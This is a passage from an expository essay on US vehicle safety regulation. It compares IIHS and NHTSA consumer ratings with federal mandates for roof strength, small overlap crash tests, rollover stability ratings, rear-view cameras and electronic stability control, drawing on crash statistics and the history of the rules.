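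The evidence that stronger roofs protect people is better than the evidence for the other ratings, because NHTSA has studied it too. IIHS researchers estimated that each additional unit of strength, such as a rise from 2 to 3, cut drivers' risk of death or incapacitating injury in single-vehicle rollovers by 24% in midsize SUVs and 22% in small cars. Kweon, working for NHTSA, analysed 1,940 people who stayed inside their vehicle during a rollover, and found that one unit reduced the odds of such an injury by about 14%. This estimate is lower partly because it excludes people who were thrown from the vehicle, and stronger roofs also make ejection less likely. It is not fully independent of the IIHS research, since some of the roof measurements came from IIHS.

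If each unit of roof strength cuts the odds by 14%, strengthening a roof from the old minimum of 1.5 to the new one of 3.0 would cut them by about 20%, and reaching the institute's top band would cut the remaining odds by another 14%. Many roofs already exceeded the old minimum, so the rule's actual benefit was probably smaller.

### Strengthening only the side that IIHS tested

By 2012 IIHS needed a harder frontal test. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) explains that people were still dying in frontal crashes although virtually all vehicles had good ratings in the moderate overlap test. The new test covered crashes that involve only a front corner of the car. Most of a car's crush zone lies in the middle half of its front, so when the outer quarter hits a tree or another car, the force bypasses this zone and goes into the wheel, which can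 end up in the driver's footwell. According to IIHS, most vehicles at first earned poor or marginal ratings in the new test.

Manufacturers responded quickly, and most vehicles soon had good ratings. But the institute tested only the driver's side. When its engineers ran the same crash on the passenger's side, they found that some manufacturers had strengthened the side that counted towards the rating and left the passenger with less protection.

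No manufacturer had broken a rule, and buyers who assumed that a good rating covered the whole front of the car had read too much into it. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and changed the conditions for its highest award. Gardner Web's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* describes the new requirement that a car protect both sides equally. IIHS has also used its awards to promote other equipment, including stability control. Most vehicles now earn good ratings on both sides, and since 2024 IIHS has combined the two tests into a single score.

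A mandate can have the same gap. The original federal roof test covered only one side, and NHTSA did not require both until 2009. In its notice on the offset proposal, the agency had also planned to examine whether to require manufacturers to pass on both sides. IIHS was able to close its own gap without anyone's approval, about five years after the test began.

The small overlap test seems to have had a modest effect on deaths across all frontal crashes. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Drivers of vehicles rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die, and the 5% reduction for vehicles rated marginal was not statistically significant. These estimates cover every kind of frontal crash, but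 IIHS has attributed only about a quarter of frontal deaths to small overlap crashes, which hit the corner of the car. If the whole benefit fell within that quarter, the risk of dying in a small overlap crash would be nearly half lower in vehicles rated good than in those rated poor.

The back seat had a similar problem for much longer. From 1995 to 2022, the moderate overlap test used one dummy, in the driver's seat. Manufacturers put better airbags and more advanced belts in the front but rarely in the back. Automotive Fleet reports that belted people in the second row of newer vehicles now have a higher risk of fatal injury than those in front, although the second row has not become more dangerous. When IIHS added a dummy behind the driver, it rated nine of the first 15 small SUVs poor.

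The updated side test had much the same effect. According to IIHS, raising the speed from 31 to 37 mph increased the crash energy by 42%, and a heavier barrier brought the total increase to 82%. Nearly every current model had a good rating in the old test, but only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned one in the new test.

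## Rollover ratings and rear-view cameras

NHTSA has twice offered buyers a rating where it had no binding rule. In 1994 it gave up on setting a minimum standard for rollover resistance, and it later rated vehicles on rollover resistance instead. In 2013 it began recommending cars with rear-view cameras, when its rule on rear visibility was more than two years late. These cases help show whether a rating leads to a binding rule sooner or makes it easier to do without one.

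### What makes a vehicle roll over

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that rollovers occurred in 7% of tow-away crashes of cars and light trucks in 1995–99 but accounted for 31% of deaths among the vehicles' occupants. In 1999 rollovers killed 10,142 people. About 95% of rollovers are "tripped", meaning that the vehicle slides sideways, usually after leaving the road, and its wheels hit a kerb, a ditch or soft ground. In the rest, a hard turn on the road tips the vehicle over.

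NHTSA rates vehicles by their static stability factor (SSF), which depends on two dimensions. The track width, T, is the distance between the left and right wheels, and H is the height of the centre of gravity. A sideways force at the wheels tips the vehicle with a leverage of H, while the vehicle's weight holds it down with a leverage of half the track width. A rigid vehicle starts to tip when force × H exceeds weight × T/2, so the force must be greater than the weight multiplied by:

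SSF = T / 2H

A car with a 60-inch track and a centre of gravity 21 inches above the road has a static stability factor (SSF) of 60 / (2 × 21) = 1.43, so tipping it takes a sideways force of 1.43 times its weight. If the centre of gravity is 27 inches up, as in a tall SUV, the SSF falls to 60 / (2 × 27) = 1.11. The formula ignores tyres and suspension, which have less influence than track width and centre-of-gravity height.

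To check the SSF against real crashes, NHTSA compared the SSFs of about 100 models with their records in 185,000 single-vehicle crashes in six states. NHTSA's *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Prevention* (2000) gives the resulting formula for the share of single-vehicle crashes that end in a rollover: 13.25 × e^(−3.3731 × SSF). For the two vehicles in the example, the formula gives about 11% and 31%.

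### The standard that NHTSA abandoned

NHTSA announced in April 1973 that it was considering a minimum standard for rollover resistance, based on driving tests. Manufacturers opposed it. General Motors said no standard was needed, but that if the government had to do something, it could publish measurements of each vehicle's geometry so buyers could compare them. The idea of a rollover rating began as a manufacturer's alternative to a mandate. NHTSA dropped its plan in 1978, after its researchers found that rollovers on a flat test surface were hard to produce and predict.

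In 1986 Congressman Timothy Wirth asked NHTSA to require a static stability factor (SSF) of at least 1.2. The agency refused the following year, saying the SSF could predict whether a vehicle would roll over in a single-vehicle crash but not how likely it was to have such a crash. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, petitioned for a standard in 1988, and NHTSA spent the next five years studying more than 100,000 crashes. In 1991 Congress ordered the agency to consider a standard formally, but allowed it to finish by announcing that it would not issue a rule, which NHTSA did in June 1994.

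NHTSA's main reason was its estimate that a minimum standard equivalent to an SSF of about 1.18 would prevent 63 deaths and 61 serious injuries, at a time when rollovers were killing thousands of people a year. No full-size van and few if any compact SUVs could have met it. Between a third and a half of compact pickups, minivans and full-size SUVs would also have failed.

The SUV in the example would need a track nearly 4 inches wider, or a centre of gravity about 1.6 inches lower, to reach 1.18. For a typical compact SUV, NHTSA calculated that a 10% improvement would require almost 6 inches of extra width and a new chassis and bodywork. Lowering the vehicle would reduce its ground clearance. The agency did not think it should outlaw a popular kind of vehicle for such a small benefit.

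The estimate was low partly because a vehicle that stays upright may still hit a tree, so NHTSA assumed that preventing the rollover would cut deaths in those crashes by only 52%. But NHTSA may also have underestimated the benefit. Public Citizen's *NHTSA’s Unfulfilled Promises Leave Us At Risk* says the agency relied in part on SUV numbers from the late 1980s, which were out of date by 1994.

NHTSA's later formula also suggests a larger effect. Under that formula, raising a vehicle's SSF by 10%, from 1.07 to 1.18, would reduce its risk of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash by about 30%. But the formula comes from comparing different models, so it does not prove that widening a particular model would reduce its risk by as much. In July 1994, IIHS and another safety group asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency reviewed and expanded its analysis, reached the same conclusion and turned them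 down in June 1996.

### From Firestone tyres to rollover stars

When NHTSA ended its work on the standard in 1994, it proposed making manufacturers label their vehicles with a stability measurement. That September, Congress blocked the labels until the National Academies had studied how best to give buyers safety information. For more than six years after NHTSA dropped the standard, buyers had neither a minimum standard nor a federal rating. Small and mid-sized SUVs carried a written rollover warning, which NHTSA replaced with a more vivid one in 1999, but neither version helped buyers compare models.

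NHTSA proposed star ratings based on the SSF in June 2000. Two months later, Firestone recalled millions of tyres whose treads could peel away. Many were on Ford Explorer SUVs, some of which had rolled over after a tyre failed, killing people inside. Congress responded that autumn with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act.

After the Firestone deaths, Congress required NHTSA, through the TREAD Act, to develop a driving test of rollover resistance for "a consumer information program", but still did not order a minimum standard. The act gave NHTSA until November 2002 to test vehicles and decide how to publish the results. NHTSA had already proposed rating vehicles, so the crisis explains the driving test but not the original decision to rate them.

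The first ratings came out on 9 January 2001, as NHTSA's *Slater Announces First Rollover Resistance Ratings* (2001) records. These were the bands:

| Stars | SSF | Risk of rollover in a single-vehicle crash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 or more | Under 10% |
| 4 | 1.25–1.44 | 10–20% |
| 3 | 1.13–1.24 | 20–30% |
| 2 | 1.04–1.12 | 30–40% |
| 1 | 1.03 or less | Over 40% |

The car in the example would get four stars and the SUV two. Among the 2001 models that NHTSA rated, most cars received four or five stars and most SUVs two or three. These stars show how likely a single-vehicle crash is to turn into a rollover, whereas the stars for frontal and side crashes estimate the chance of injury. Wearing seat belts greatly improves occupants' odds of surviving a rollover.

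By this time manufacturers no longer supported the kind of rating that General Motors had suggested. In 1973 their trade association had told NHTSA that the SSF captured the basic influences on rollover. That association's successor now argued that a rating would mislead people because the driver and the road mattered so much, and it submitted a study in which the SSF accounted for only 3 to 8% of the variation in rollovers.

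NHTSA rejected this argument in *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance* (2001). In the agency's original analysis, differences in drivers and roads explained 58% of the variation in rollover rates between models, and adding the SSF raised this to 88%. The two sides probably disagreed partly because NHTSA was predicting average rates for each model, while the industry's consultants were predicting the outcomes of individual crashes, which depend much more on chance. Averages are more useful to someone choosing between models. According to the National Academies' *Consumer Information*, the SSF is a useful measure, but the statistics NHTSA used to turn it into stars had deficiencies.

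### Adding a driving test

Work Truck's *Consumers Union Dissatisfied with New Rollover Rating System* (2001) reports that Consumers Union objected to NHTSA basing its rollover stars on vehicle dimensions alone. The group preferred this information to none, but wanted driving tests.

NHTSA had a good reason to hesitate. In a steering test, one vehicle might grip the road until two wheels lift at high speed, while another spins out at a much lower speed with all its wheels on the ground. The second appears more resistant to rolling over, even though the test doesn't measure whether it would roll over if it slid into a kerb. A manufacturer could also improve its result by fitting tyres with less grip, which would make the vehicle harder to control.

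The National Academies recommended using driving tests to supplement the SSF rather than replace it, and Consumers Union supported the combination. NHTSA added a test called the Fishhook starting with the 2004 model year, as it announced in the Federal Register. In the version NHTSA proposed in 2002, the vehicle travels at up to 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way, then reverses it just as the body leans furthest. The agency planned to run the test with only a driver and instruments on board, and again with a 175-pound dummy in every rear seat.

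It is unclear how much the stars changed what people bought or what manufacturers built. The National Academies could find no data on buyers' reactions beyond figures on visits to NHTSA's website. NHTSA pointed to the improvement in frontal crash ratings as the best indication of what rollover ratings could achieve. That comparison is weak, because a manufacturer can improve a frontal score with better belts and airbags, but can raise the SSF only by making the vehicle wider or lowering its centre of gravity.

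### Whether the stars excused the missing standard

IIHS, Consumers Union and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety did not object to publishing the SSF, but they told NHTSA that information was not enough. They wanted a binding standard based on a driving test. The agency agreed that a standard would be desirable but repeated its reasons for not setting one.

Another objection was that NHTSA should not rate any aspect of safety before setting a minimum standard for it. The agency replied that it could justify only a standard low enough for small pickups and SUVs to meet. It argued that such a standard would do almost nothing and that writing it would delay useful information. This is a fairly strong defence of the rating, which could warn buyers about vehicles that NHTSA was unwilling to ban.

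Public Citizen's answer is harder to dismiss. When NHTSA abandoned the stability standard, it promised to protect people in rollovers in other ways, including stronger roofs and window glass that would keep them inside. Public Citizen complained that the agency had issued none of these regulations. NHTSA issued the tougher roof standard in 2009, 15 years after the promise.

NHTSA decided against a rollover standard more than six years before it published any stars, so the rating filled the standard's place but did not cause the agency to abandon it. The promise of better information did make the decision easier to defend, because NHTSA could say that buyers would at least know the risk. The agency never set a minimum SSF. The later federal mandate aimed at rollovers required electronic stability control, which helps drivers stay on the road. According to PolicyRisk, NHTSA's August 2026 proposal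 to drop the Fishhook test would keep the SSF stars on the agency's website and on window stickers.

### A law on rear visibility

In October 2002 a father reversing an SUV ran over and killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, whom he had not seen. Safety groups campaigned for a law in the boy's name. Edmunds reports that the carmakers' main trade association opposed it for years before supporting the final version. NHTSA later estimated that reversing cars and light trucks killed 210 people a year and injured 15,000. Many of the dead were small children, and the driver was often a relative.

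The *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* (2008) became law on 28 February 2008. It required the government to start work on a rear-visibility rule within 12 months and issue it within 36, by the end of February 2011. Manufacturers would have to comply fully within 48 months of the rule. The act did not require cameras, and the government could set new deadlines if it explained the delay to Congress.

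The act required a standard for rear visibility, but for power windows, another danger to children, it allowed information to take the place of a mandate. It told the government to consider requiring windows that reverse when they meet an obstruction. If the government decided against a standard, it had to publish a list of the vehicles that had such windows.

### Three years late

NHTSA published its proposal on 7 December 2010, less than three months before the final rule was due, and held a public hearing in March 2011, after the deadline. The government postponed the rule again in February 2012. In a 2013 letter, it gave Congress a new date of 2 January 2015 and said that NHTSA would consider adding cameras to its ratings programme.

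That September, NHTSA put cameras on its list of recommended features. To qualify, a camera had to meet criteria for the area it showed, the size of the image and how quickly the image appeared. NHTSA based these criteria on its proposed rule, so the rating used a test written for a future mandate. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) says the recommendation was "not a substitute" for the rule.

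Safety groups did not accept it as one either, and they sued the Department of Transportation over the delay (PowerNation, *All New U.S. Cars Now Required To Have Backup Cameras*, 2018). NHTSA issued the rule on 31 March 2014, 37 months after the original deadline but nine months before the latest one.

The rule requires that the driver be able to see an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the vehicle within two seconds of selecting reverse. NHTSA expected manufacturers to use cameras because cheaper alternatives had performed badly. Drivers with only a warning sensor tended to ignore it, or to pause briefly and keep reversing. In NHTSA's early experiments, an object popped up where drivers could not see it directly. About 55% of drivers with a camera avoided it, and none of those without one did.

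Later tests with more varied drivers lowered the agency's estimate to 37%. NHTSA judged that a wide-angle camera could make 90% of these crashes avoidable, so it estimated that such cameras would prevent about 33% of them (0.90 × 0.37). About two-thirds of these crashes would remain, and the rear automatic braking that NHTSA proposed to rate in 2026 could prevent some of them.

### How many cars already had cameras

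| Step | Date | New vehicles with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA proposes the rule | December 2010 | About 20%, by NHTSA's assumption |
| Original deadline passes | February 2011 | Nearly 20% of 2011 models |
| NHTSA recommends cameras | September 2013 | About 57% of 2014 models |
| NHTSA issues the rule | March 2014 | About 57% of 2014 models |
| Rule takes full effect | May 2018 | 100% required; NHTSA had projected 73% without the rule |

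Cameras spread quickly while NHTSA was missing its deadlines, but very little of that spread can be due to the rating. Manufacturers had already planned their 2014 models when the agency began recommending cameras. Six months later, the final rule gave them a much stronger reason to fit cameras to the vehicles that still lacked them.

NHTSA thought most of the growth in rear-view cameras came from ordinary demand. More cars already had a screen for navigation, which reduced the cost of adding a camera from as much as $142 to about $45. Drivers also liked cameras for parking, and some were buying kits to install themselves. Honda had made cameras standard on 94% of its vehicles by 2013.

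But manufacturers had known since 2008 that a rule was coming, and it is cheaper to add equipment during a redesign than afterwards. To allow for this, NHTSA also calculated a lower figure for demand alone, assuming that half of the recent acceleration was due to the expected rule. In that case, 59% of new vehicles would have had cameras by 2018 without the law or the rule, compared with 73% if demand explained all the growth. Because the one-half share was an assumption, these figures do not show how much the expected mandate contributed.

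The mandate also improved the cameras. Most of those on sale did not meet every requirement, so NHTSA gave manufacturers until May 2018 to comply with rules such as those on durability and response time. In one crash NHTSA investigated, a BMW driver began reversing before the screen had started up and hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt.

The recommendation therefore did little to speed up the rule or the spread of cameras. It stood in for the missing rule for only six months, although it looks like an excuse for the delay because the government offered it to Congress along with a request for more time. If the rule had met its original deadline, every new car would have had to comply by early 2015, more than three years sooner.

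Without the 2008 act, NHTSA might not have issued a rear-visibility rule. It expected the rule to prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year by adding cameras to the 27% of new vehicles that would otherwise lack them. It estimated the annual cost at $546 million to $620 million and the annual benefits at $265 million to $396 million, though it argued that these figures could not capture what it means for a parent to kill their own child. In 1994 it had rejected a rollover standard that it expected to prevent 63 deaths. The outcomes differed partly because a camera can go on any car, while the rollover standard would have forced manufacturers to redesign or abandon whole types of vehicle. But Congress had also allowed NHTSA to decide against a rollover standard, and it did not give the agency that choice on rear visibility.

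## Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) fits the popular story better than any earlier feature. Carmakers began selling it in the United States in 1997, when no federal standard required it. Researchers then found that vehicles with ESC had far fewer crashes than vehicles without it. NHTSA made it compulsory in April 2007, when about 29% of new vehicles already came with it, and hardly anyone objected. But Congress had ordered a rule on rollovers in 2005, so manufacturers may have fitted some of the later systems because they expected a mandate.

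### How the system works

In ordinary driving, a car turns in proportion to how far the driver turns the wheel. On dry pavement, this stops being true once sideways acceleration passes about half that of gravity. The tyres are then close to their limit of grip, the car responds late or by the wrong amount, and the driver's usual steering habits no longer work. The rear may slide outwards until the car spins, or the front may slide and the car may go straight on.

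An ESC system measures the steering wheel angle, the car's speed, its sideways acceleration and its yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates about a vertical axis. A car that takes 10 seconds to drive halfway round a circle has a yaw rate of 18 degrees per second. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), which contains the final rule, explains how the computer uses these readings. If the car has speed v and sideways acceleration a, the radius of its path is v²/a, and the yaw rate that matches this path is v divided by the radius, or a/v.

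Suppose a car takes a left-hand bend at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Its path has a radius of 100 metres, so its yaw rate should be 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. If the sensor reads 18 degrees per second, the car is rotating faster than its path is curving, so the rear has begun to slide. The computer briefly brakes the right front wheel, which swings the nose back to the right.

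If the yaw rate is too low for the angle of the steering wheel, the front is sliding instead, and the computer brakes the left rear wheel to turn the car further into the bend. In both cases it can also cut engine power and brake other wheels to slow the car.

Steering loses much of its effect near the limit of the tyres' grip, even for an expert, but braking a single wheel still turns the car strongly. But ESC cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast for a bend will still drift off the road, though it won't spin. The system also cannot help a driver who has fallen asleep. It prevents rollovers mainly by keeping vehicles away from the kerbs, ditches and soft ground that trip them.

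### From luxury models to 29% of sales

Mercedes-Benz and BMW put ESC in some of their expensive models in 1997. Dang (2004), an early evaluation for NHTSA, records that Mercedes had made it standard on all but one model by 2000, and BMW on all models by 2001. NHTSA slides from 2004, which used figures from the ESC Coalition, show that 29 makes offered it on 124 models that year and that it was standard on 75 of them.

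| Model year | New vehicles with ESC |
|---|---|
| 1997 | A few luxury models |
| 2003 | 7.4% or 10%, in two NHTSA estimates |
| 2004 | About 9%, according to the ESC Coalition |
| 2006 | 29% |
| 2009 | 55% required |
| 2010 | 75% required |
| 2011 | 95% required; manufacturers had planned 71% before the rule |
| 2012 | 100% required |

Automotive Fleet reports that ESC was standard on 40% of 2006 models and optional on another 15%. Only 29% of the vehicles sold had it, so the models with standard ESC must have sold in smaller numbers than average, which would make sense if they were still mostly expensive.

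### Comparing the same models with and without it

Because manufacturers added ESC to models they were already selling, researchers could compare vehicles that were nearly the same apart from the new system. Dang used 1997 to 2002 crash records from five states to compare models with standard ESC against earlier versions of the same models. Dang used crashes between vehicles as a control, assuming that ESC had no effect on them.

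Cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 multi-vehicle crashes, or 7.6 single-vehicle crashes per 100 multi-vehicle crashes. Cars with ESC had 699 and 14,090, or 5.0 per 100, a reduction of 35%. For SUVs, the ratio fell from 7.9 to 2.6 per 100, a reduction of 67%. In national records of fatal crashes, single-vehicle crashes fell by 30% for cars and 63% for SUVs.

Dang rightly called these results preliminary. Mercedes and BMW models made up 61% of the cars, and Toyota and Lexus models made up 78% of the SUVs. Some models had changed in other ways when they gained ESC. In the fatal single-vehicle crashes, 58% of people in SUVs with ESC were wearing seat belts, compared with 49% in SUVs without it. This difference may have exaggerated the benefit of ESC. However, if ESC also prevented some multi-vehicle crashes, the method would understate its effect.

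IIHS published its own study a month later, in October 2004. It compared crash rates per registered vehicle for otherwise identical models with and without ESC, using two years of police reports from seven states and three years of fatal crashes nationwide. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* lists makes from Audi to Volvo in the sample. For cars and SUVs together, ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by about 41% and fatal single-vehicle crashes by 56%. But a spokesman quoted in CBS News' *More-Stable Cars Would Save Lives* said it was too early to recommend making ESC standard on every vehicle, because researchers did not yet know which versions worked best.

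By June 2006, with data from another year of crashes and more models, IIHS had changed its mind and said that every vehicle should have ESC. A new result in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Could Prevent Nearly One-Third Of All Fatal Crashes* (2006) helps explain the change: fatal multi-vehicle crashes also fell, by 32%. Fatal crashes of all types fell by 43%. Claims Journal (2006) reports that single-vehicle rollovers fell by 80% for SUVs and 77% for cars, and that IIHS thought ESC could prevent as many as 10,000 of the country's 34,000 fatal crashes a year.

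NHTSA enlarged its study too, to seven states and vehicles up to the 2004 model year. The number of single-vehicle crashes involving vehicles with ESC rose from 699 to 2,251 for cars and from 95 to 553 for SUVs. The agency also chose a better control group, made up of crashes that ESC could hardly have prevented, such as those in which the vehicle was parked or another driver hit it from behind. These were the results NHTSA used for the rule:

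| Type of crash | Reduction for cars | Reduction for SUVs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle | 34% | 59% |
| Single-vehicle rollover | 71% | 84% |
| Fatal single-vehicle | 35% | 67% |
| Fatal single-vehicle rollover | 69% | 88% |

The figures for fatal rollovers come from few crashes. Only 12 of them involved cars with ESC and 9 involved SUVs with it.

A University of Iowa driving simulator study provided evidence that did not depend on who bought which car. Researchers put 120 people through three emergencies: a vehicle backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. Half drove with ESC switched on. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and 6 of 179 with it, a reduction of 88%. The study tested only situations in which ESC might help, so the reduction on real roads should be smaller.

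Estimates of the effect on all fatal crashes varied much more. *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007) estimated a reduction of 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks, well below the 43% from IIHS. A later IIHS study lowered that estimate to 33%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) systems can reduce the risk of fatal crashes* (2013).

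The early estimates for rollovers were probably too high as well. A 2011 notice in the Federal Register gives a reduction in fatal rollovers of 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks. NHTSA later used crashes from 2013 to 2015 and found that ESC reduced rollovers by about 48% when the rollover was the first harmful event in the crash. But the 2011 notice also puts the reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars at 55%, compared with the 35% the rule had assumed. The estimates vary, but even the lowest are large for a single piece of equipment.

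### The order from Congress

In 2005 Congress passed a highway law called the Safe, Accountable, Flexible, Efficient Transportation Equity Act: A Legacy for Users (SAFETEA-LU). It ordered the Department of Transportation to write several safety rules, including one to prevent rollovers. The rollover rule had to set performance criteria "consistent with stability enhancing technologies". Congress did not name ESC, and NHTSA read the wording as letting it choose the technology. The agency had to propose a rule by 1 October 2006 and issue a final one by 1 April 2009.

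The 1966 act already gave NHTSA the power to require ESC without this law. In 2003 the agency had adopted a plan to reduce rollovers, and in 2004 it had published Dang's first results. So Congress may have done more to guarantee a rule than to start one. The agency finished the ESC rule almost two years early, but later issued its rear-view camera rule three years late.

In April 2006 NHTSA wrote to seven manufacturers to ask how many vehicles they planned to equip with ESC. The six that replied together built about 87% of new cars and light trucks. On 18 September the agency published its proposal, which would require 30% of each manufacturer's 2009 models to comply, rising to 60%, 90% and finally 100% by the 2012 model year.

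After receiving comments and reviewing the manufacturers' plans again, NHTSA raised the first three figures to 55%, 75% and 95%. It chose them so that no manufacturer would have to add ESC to a model unless it already planned to offer the system there, at least as an option. It stopped at 95% for 2011 to spare manufacturers the cost of redesigning a few models that they were about to discontinue. Companies that exceeded the requirement in one year could use the surplus as credit in later years. Most manufacturers could meet the requirements for the first two years without changing their plans.

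Manufacturers, suppliers and safety groups overwhelmingly supported a standard but disagreed about its details. A few members of the public objected to the cost, or to a computer taking over from the driver. One of them, Mr Kiefer, suggested that NHTSA first standardise the systems that manufacturers chose to install, and treat this as a trial before requiring ESC on every vehicle. Voluntary sales had already provided such a trial. NHTSA answered that millions of vehicles on American roads already had ESC and that it knew of no significant problems with how the systems worked.

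### A minimum that most systems already met

The new standard, FMVSS 126, combines a driving test with a list of required equipment. In the test, the car coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way, then the other, and then straightens it. The machine repeats this with larger and larger turns, which would make most vehicles without ESC spin. One second after the wheel is straight, the car's yaw rate must be no more than 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%.

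A car that barely responded to the steering wheel could also pass that test, so NHTSA added a minimum for sideways movement. The car must move at least 6 feet sideways, or 5 feet for heavier vehicles, within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering.

NHTSA had no repeatable test for the other kind of skid, in which the front slides and the car fails to turn, and developing one would have taken several more years. The agency instead required hardware and software capable of correcting that skid, and let its inspectors ask manufacturers for documents explaining how the system did so. It took its definition of ESC largely from a 2004 report by the engineering society SAE. The airbag rule had stalled in 1972 because NHTSA lacked a suitable crash-test dummy. With ESC, the agency could require equipment that manufacturers were already selling, without waiting for a complete set of tests.

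However, the standard did little to improve the technology. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who was by then president of Public Citizen, welcomed the faster schedule in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007), but complained that the rule required less advanced systems than manufacturers were already installing. NHTSA had the power to demand more, and Claybrook feared that manufacturers would have less reason to keep selling the better versions.

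Public Citizen particularly wanted roll stability control, which some SUVs already had. NHTSA replied that there was too little evidence to judge whether it saved lives, and that manufacturers could still add it. The agency had some justification, because the law requires a standard to meet a need for safety, and NHTSA could not show that this feature did. But the steering-column standard of the 1960s also began at the level the industry had reached, and manufacturers then defeated two attempts to raise it.

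NHTSA's minimum did exclude systems that could brake only two of the wheels individually. These had reduced crashes, but by less than four-wheel systems, and they could not correct a front-wheel skid. NHTSA also required the system to be able to cut engine power, and it standardised the warning lights. A driver may switch ESC off, for example to get out of deep sand, but it must come back on the next time the car starts, with a few exceptions for off-road driving.

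### What the rule added

NHTSA counted only the benefits of going beyond what manufacturers had planned. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) starts from the 71% of 2011 models that they expected to equip and attributes only the remaining 29% to the rule:

| | Lives saved per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| ESC on every vehicle on the road | 5,319–9,611 | 100% |
| Credited to vehicles that manufacturers planned to equip | 3,772–7,077 | 71–74% |
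| Credited to the rule | 1,547–2,534 | 26–29% |

By this calculation, voluntary fitting accounts for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, which strongly supports the popular story. But the manufacturers submitted their plans in the summer of 2006, about a year after Congress had ordered a rule, and NHTSA acknowledged that the plans "may also reflect" that order. If they did, the 71% includes some vehicles that manufacturers would not have equipped without the prospect of a mandate, and the calculation understates the law's effect.

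The 29% figure for 2006 models is better evidence of what manufacturers chose to do, because they had planned most of those vehicles before the law passed. The share would almost certainly have kept rising after 2006 without a law, though nobody can say how quickly.

The calculation could also overstate the rule's long-term effect. It treats 71% as the level at which voluntary fitting would have stopped, but the market might have continued towards 100% after 2011. NHTSA expected this to happen eventually if nothing was wrong with the market, since the benefits were so much larger than the cost.

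It suggested that one reason the market might fall short is that some of the benefit of stability control goes to people outside the car, such as drivers the car would otherwise have hit or held up in traffic, and a buyer has little reason to pay for that. The Sun Journal (2006) also lists cost and customer confusion as obstacles. Manufacturers sold the same technology under names such as StabiliTrak, Active Handling and Dynamic Stability Control, so even a buyer who wanted it might not have known whether a car had it.

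Adding ESC cost about $111 if a vehicle already had antilock brakes and $479 if it needed those as well. Manufacturers planned to put antilock brakes on 99% of their 2011 light trucks but on fewer of their cars, so the rule added an average of $90 to the price of a car and $29 to that of a light truck. Cars accounted for $723 million of the rule's $985 million annual cost. Most of the vehicles that still lacked ESC were probably cheaper cars, and a rule was the surest way to get ESC to their buyers.

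Even with these costs, the rule was very cost-effective. NHTSA estimated that it would cost less than $450,000 for each life saved, counting prevented injuries as fractions of a life. The agency considered requiring ESC only on light trucks, where it worked best, but rejected this because including cars would save more than 900 additional lives a year.

### Why manufacturers fitted it early

Crash data cannot explain why manufacturers first installed ESC. Mercedes and BMW had made it standard on nearly all their cars by 2001, and the earliest studies of its effect on real crashes, from Europe and Japan, date from 2003. A more likely reason is competition between makers of expensive cars, whose customers will pay for new technology. The American studies also came rather late to explain much of the rise to 29%, because they appeared only about a year before the 2006 models went on sale. In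 that time, some manufacturers may have been able to make an optional system standard, but they could hardly have redesigned a vehicle. The studies probably influenced plans for later models more, and they were essential to the rule.

Carmakers had also been adding ESC to SUVs for years to reduce rollovers, according to the Sun Journal. The Firestone deaths had made that danger notorious, and NHTSA credits its rollover stars with leading manufacturers to build wider SUVs and add roll stability control to some of them. The ratings probably encouraged ESC too, but only to a limited extent. ESC can help a vehicle in the Fishhook driving test, but the stars do not reflect its main benefit, keeping the vehicle on the road.

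IIHS also used its Top Safety Pick award to promote ESC. But in October 2004 the institute was still unwilling to recommend ESC for every vehicle, so the award cannot have caused the early growth. NHTSA's list of recommended technologies began even later, with 2011 models, when the law already required ESC on 95% of them.

Evidence about liability is scarce. NHTSA mentions it only in a footnote to its analysis, where it says that drivers who cause crashes rarely pay the full cost and that their victims rarely receive full compensation. This suggests that fear of being sued gave car buyers little reason to pay for ESC. Manufacturers may have worried about rollover lawsuits, but the footnote does not cover that.

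After 2005 it becomes hard to separate the effect of competition from that of the expected mandate. On 13 September 2006 Ford announced that all its cars and light trucks would have ESC as standard by the 2010 model year, two years before the eventual legal deadline. NHTSA published its proposed ESC mandate five days later. Ford may have wanted to match its rivals or to get credit for something it would soon have to do, and the timing fits both explanations.

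### Lives saved so far

Kahane estimates that ESC saved 6,169 lives through the end of 2012, including 1,362 in 2012 alone: 824 people in light trucks, 500 in cars and 38 motorcyclists whom a vehicle would otherwise have hit. Only 20% of the cars and 22% of the light trucks on the road had ESC that year. If the rest had benefited equally, ESC would have saved about 6,500 lives in 2012, which is within the range NHTSA predicted in 2007. This is only a rough check, because newer vehicles and their drivers differ from older ones.

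These figures include both voluntary and mandated systems. Many of the vehicles with ESC in 2012 predated the phase-in, which began with 2009 models, so some people survived because manufacturers had installed ESC before the rule required it.

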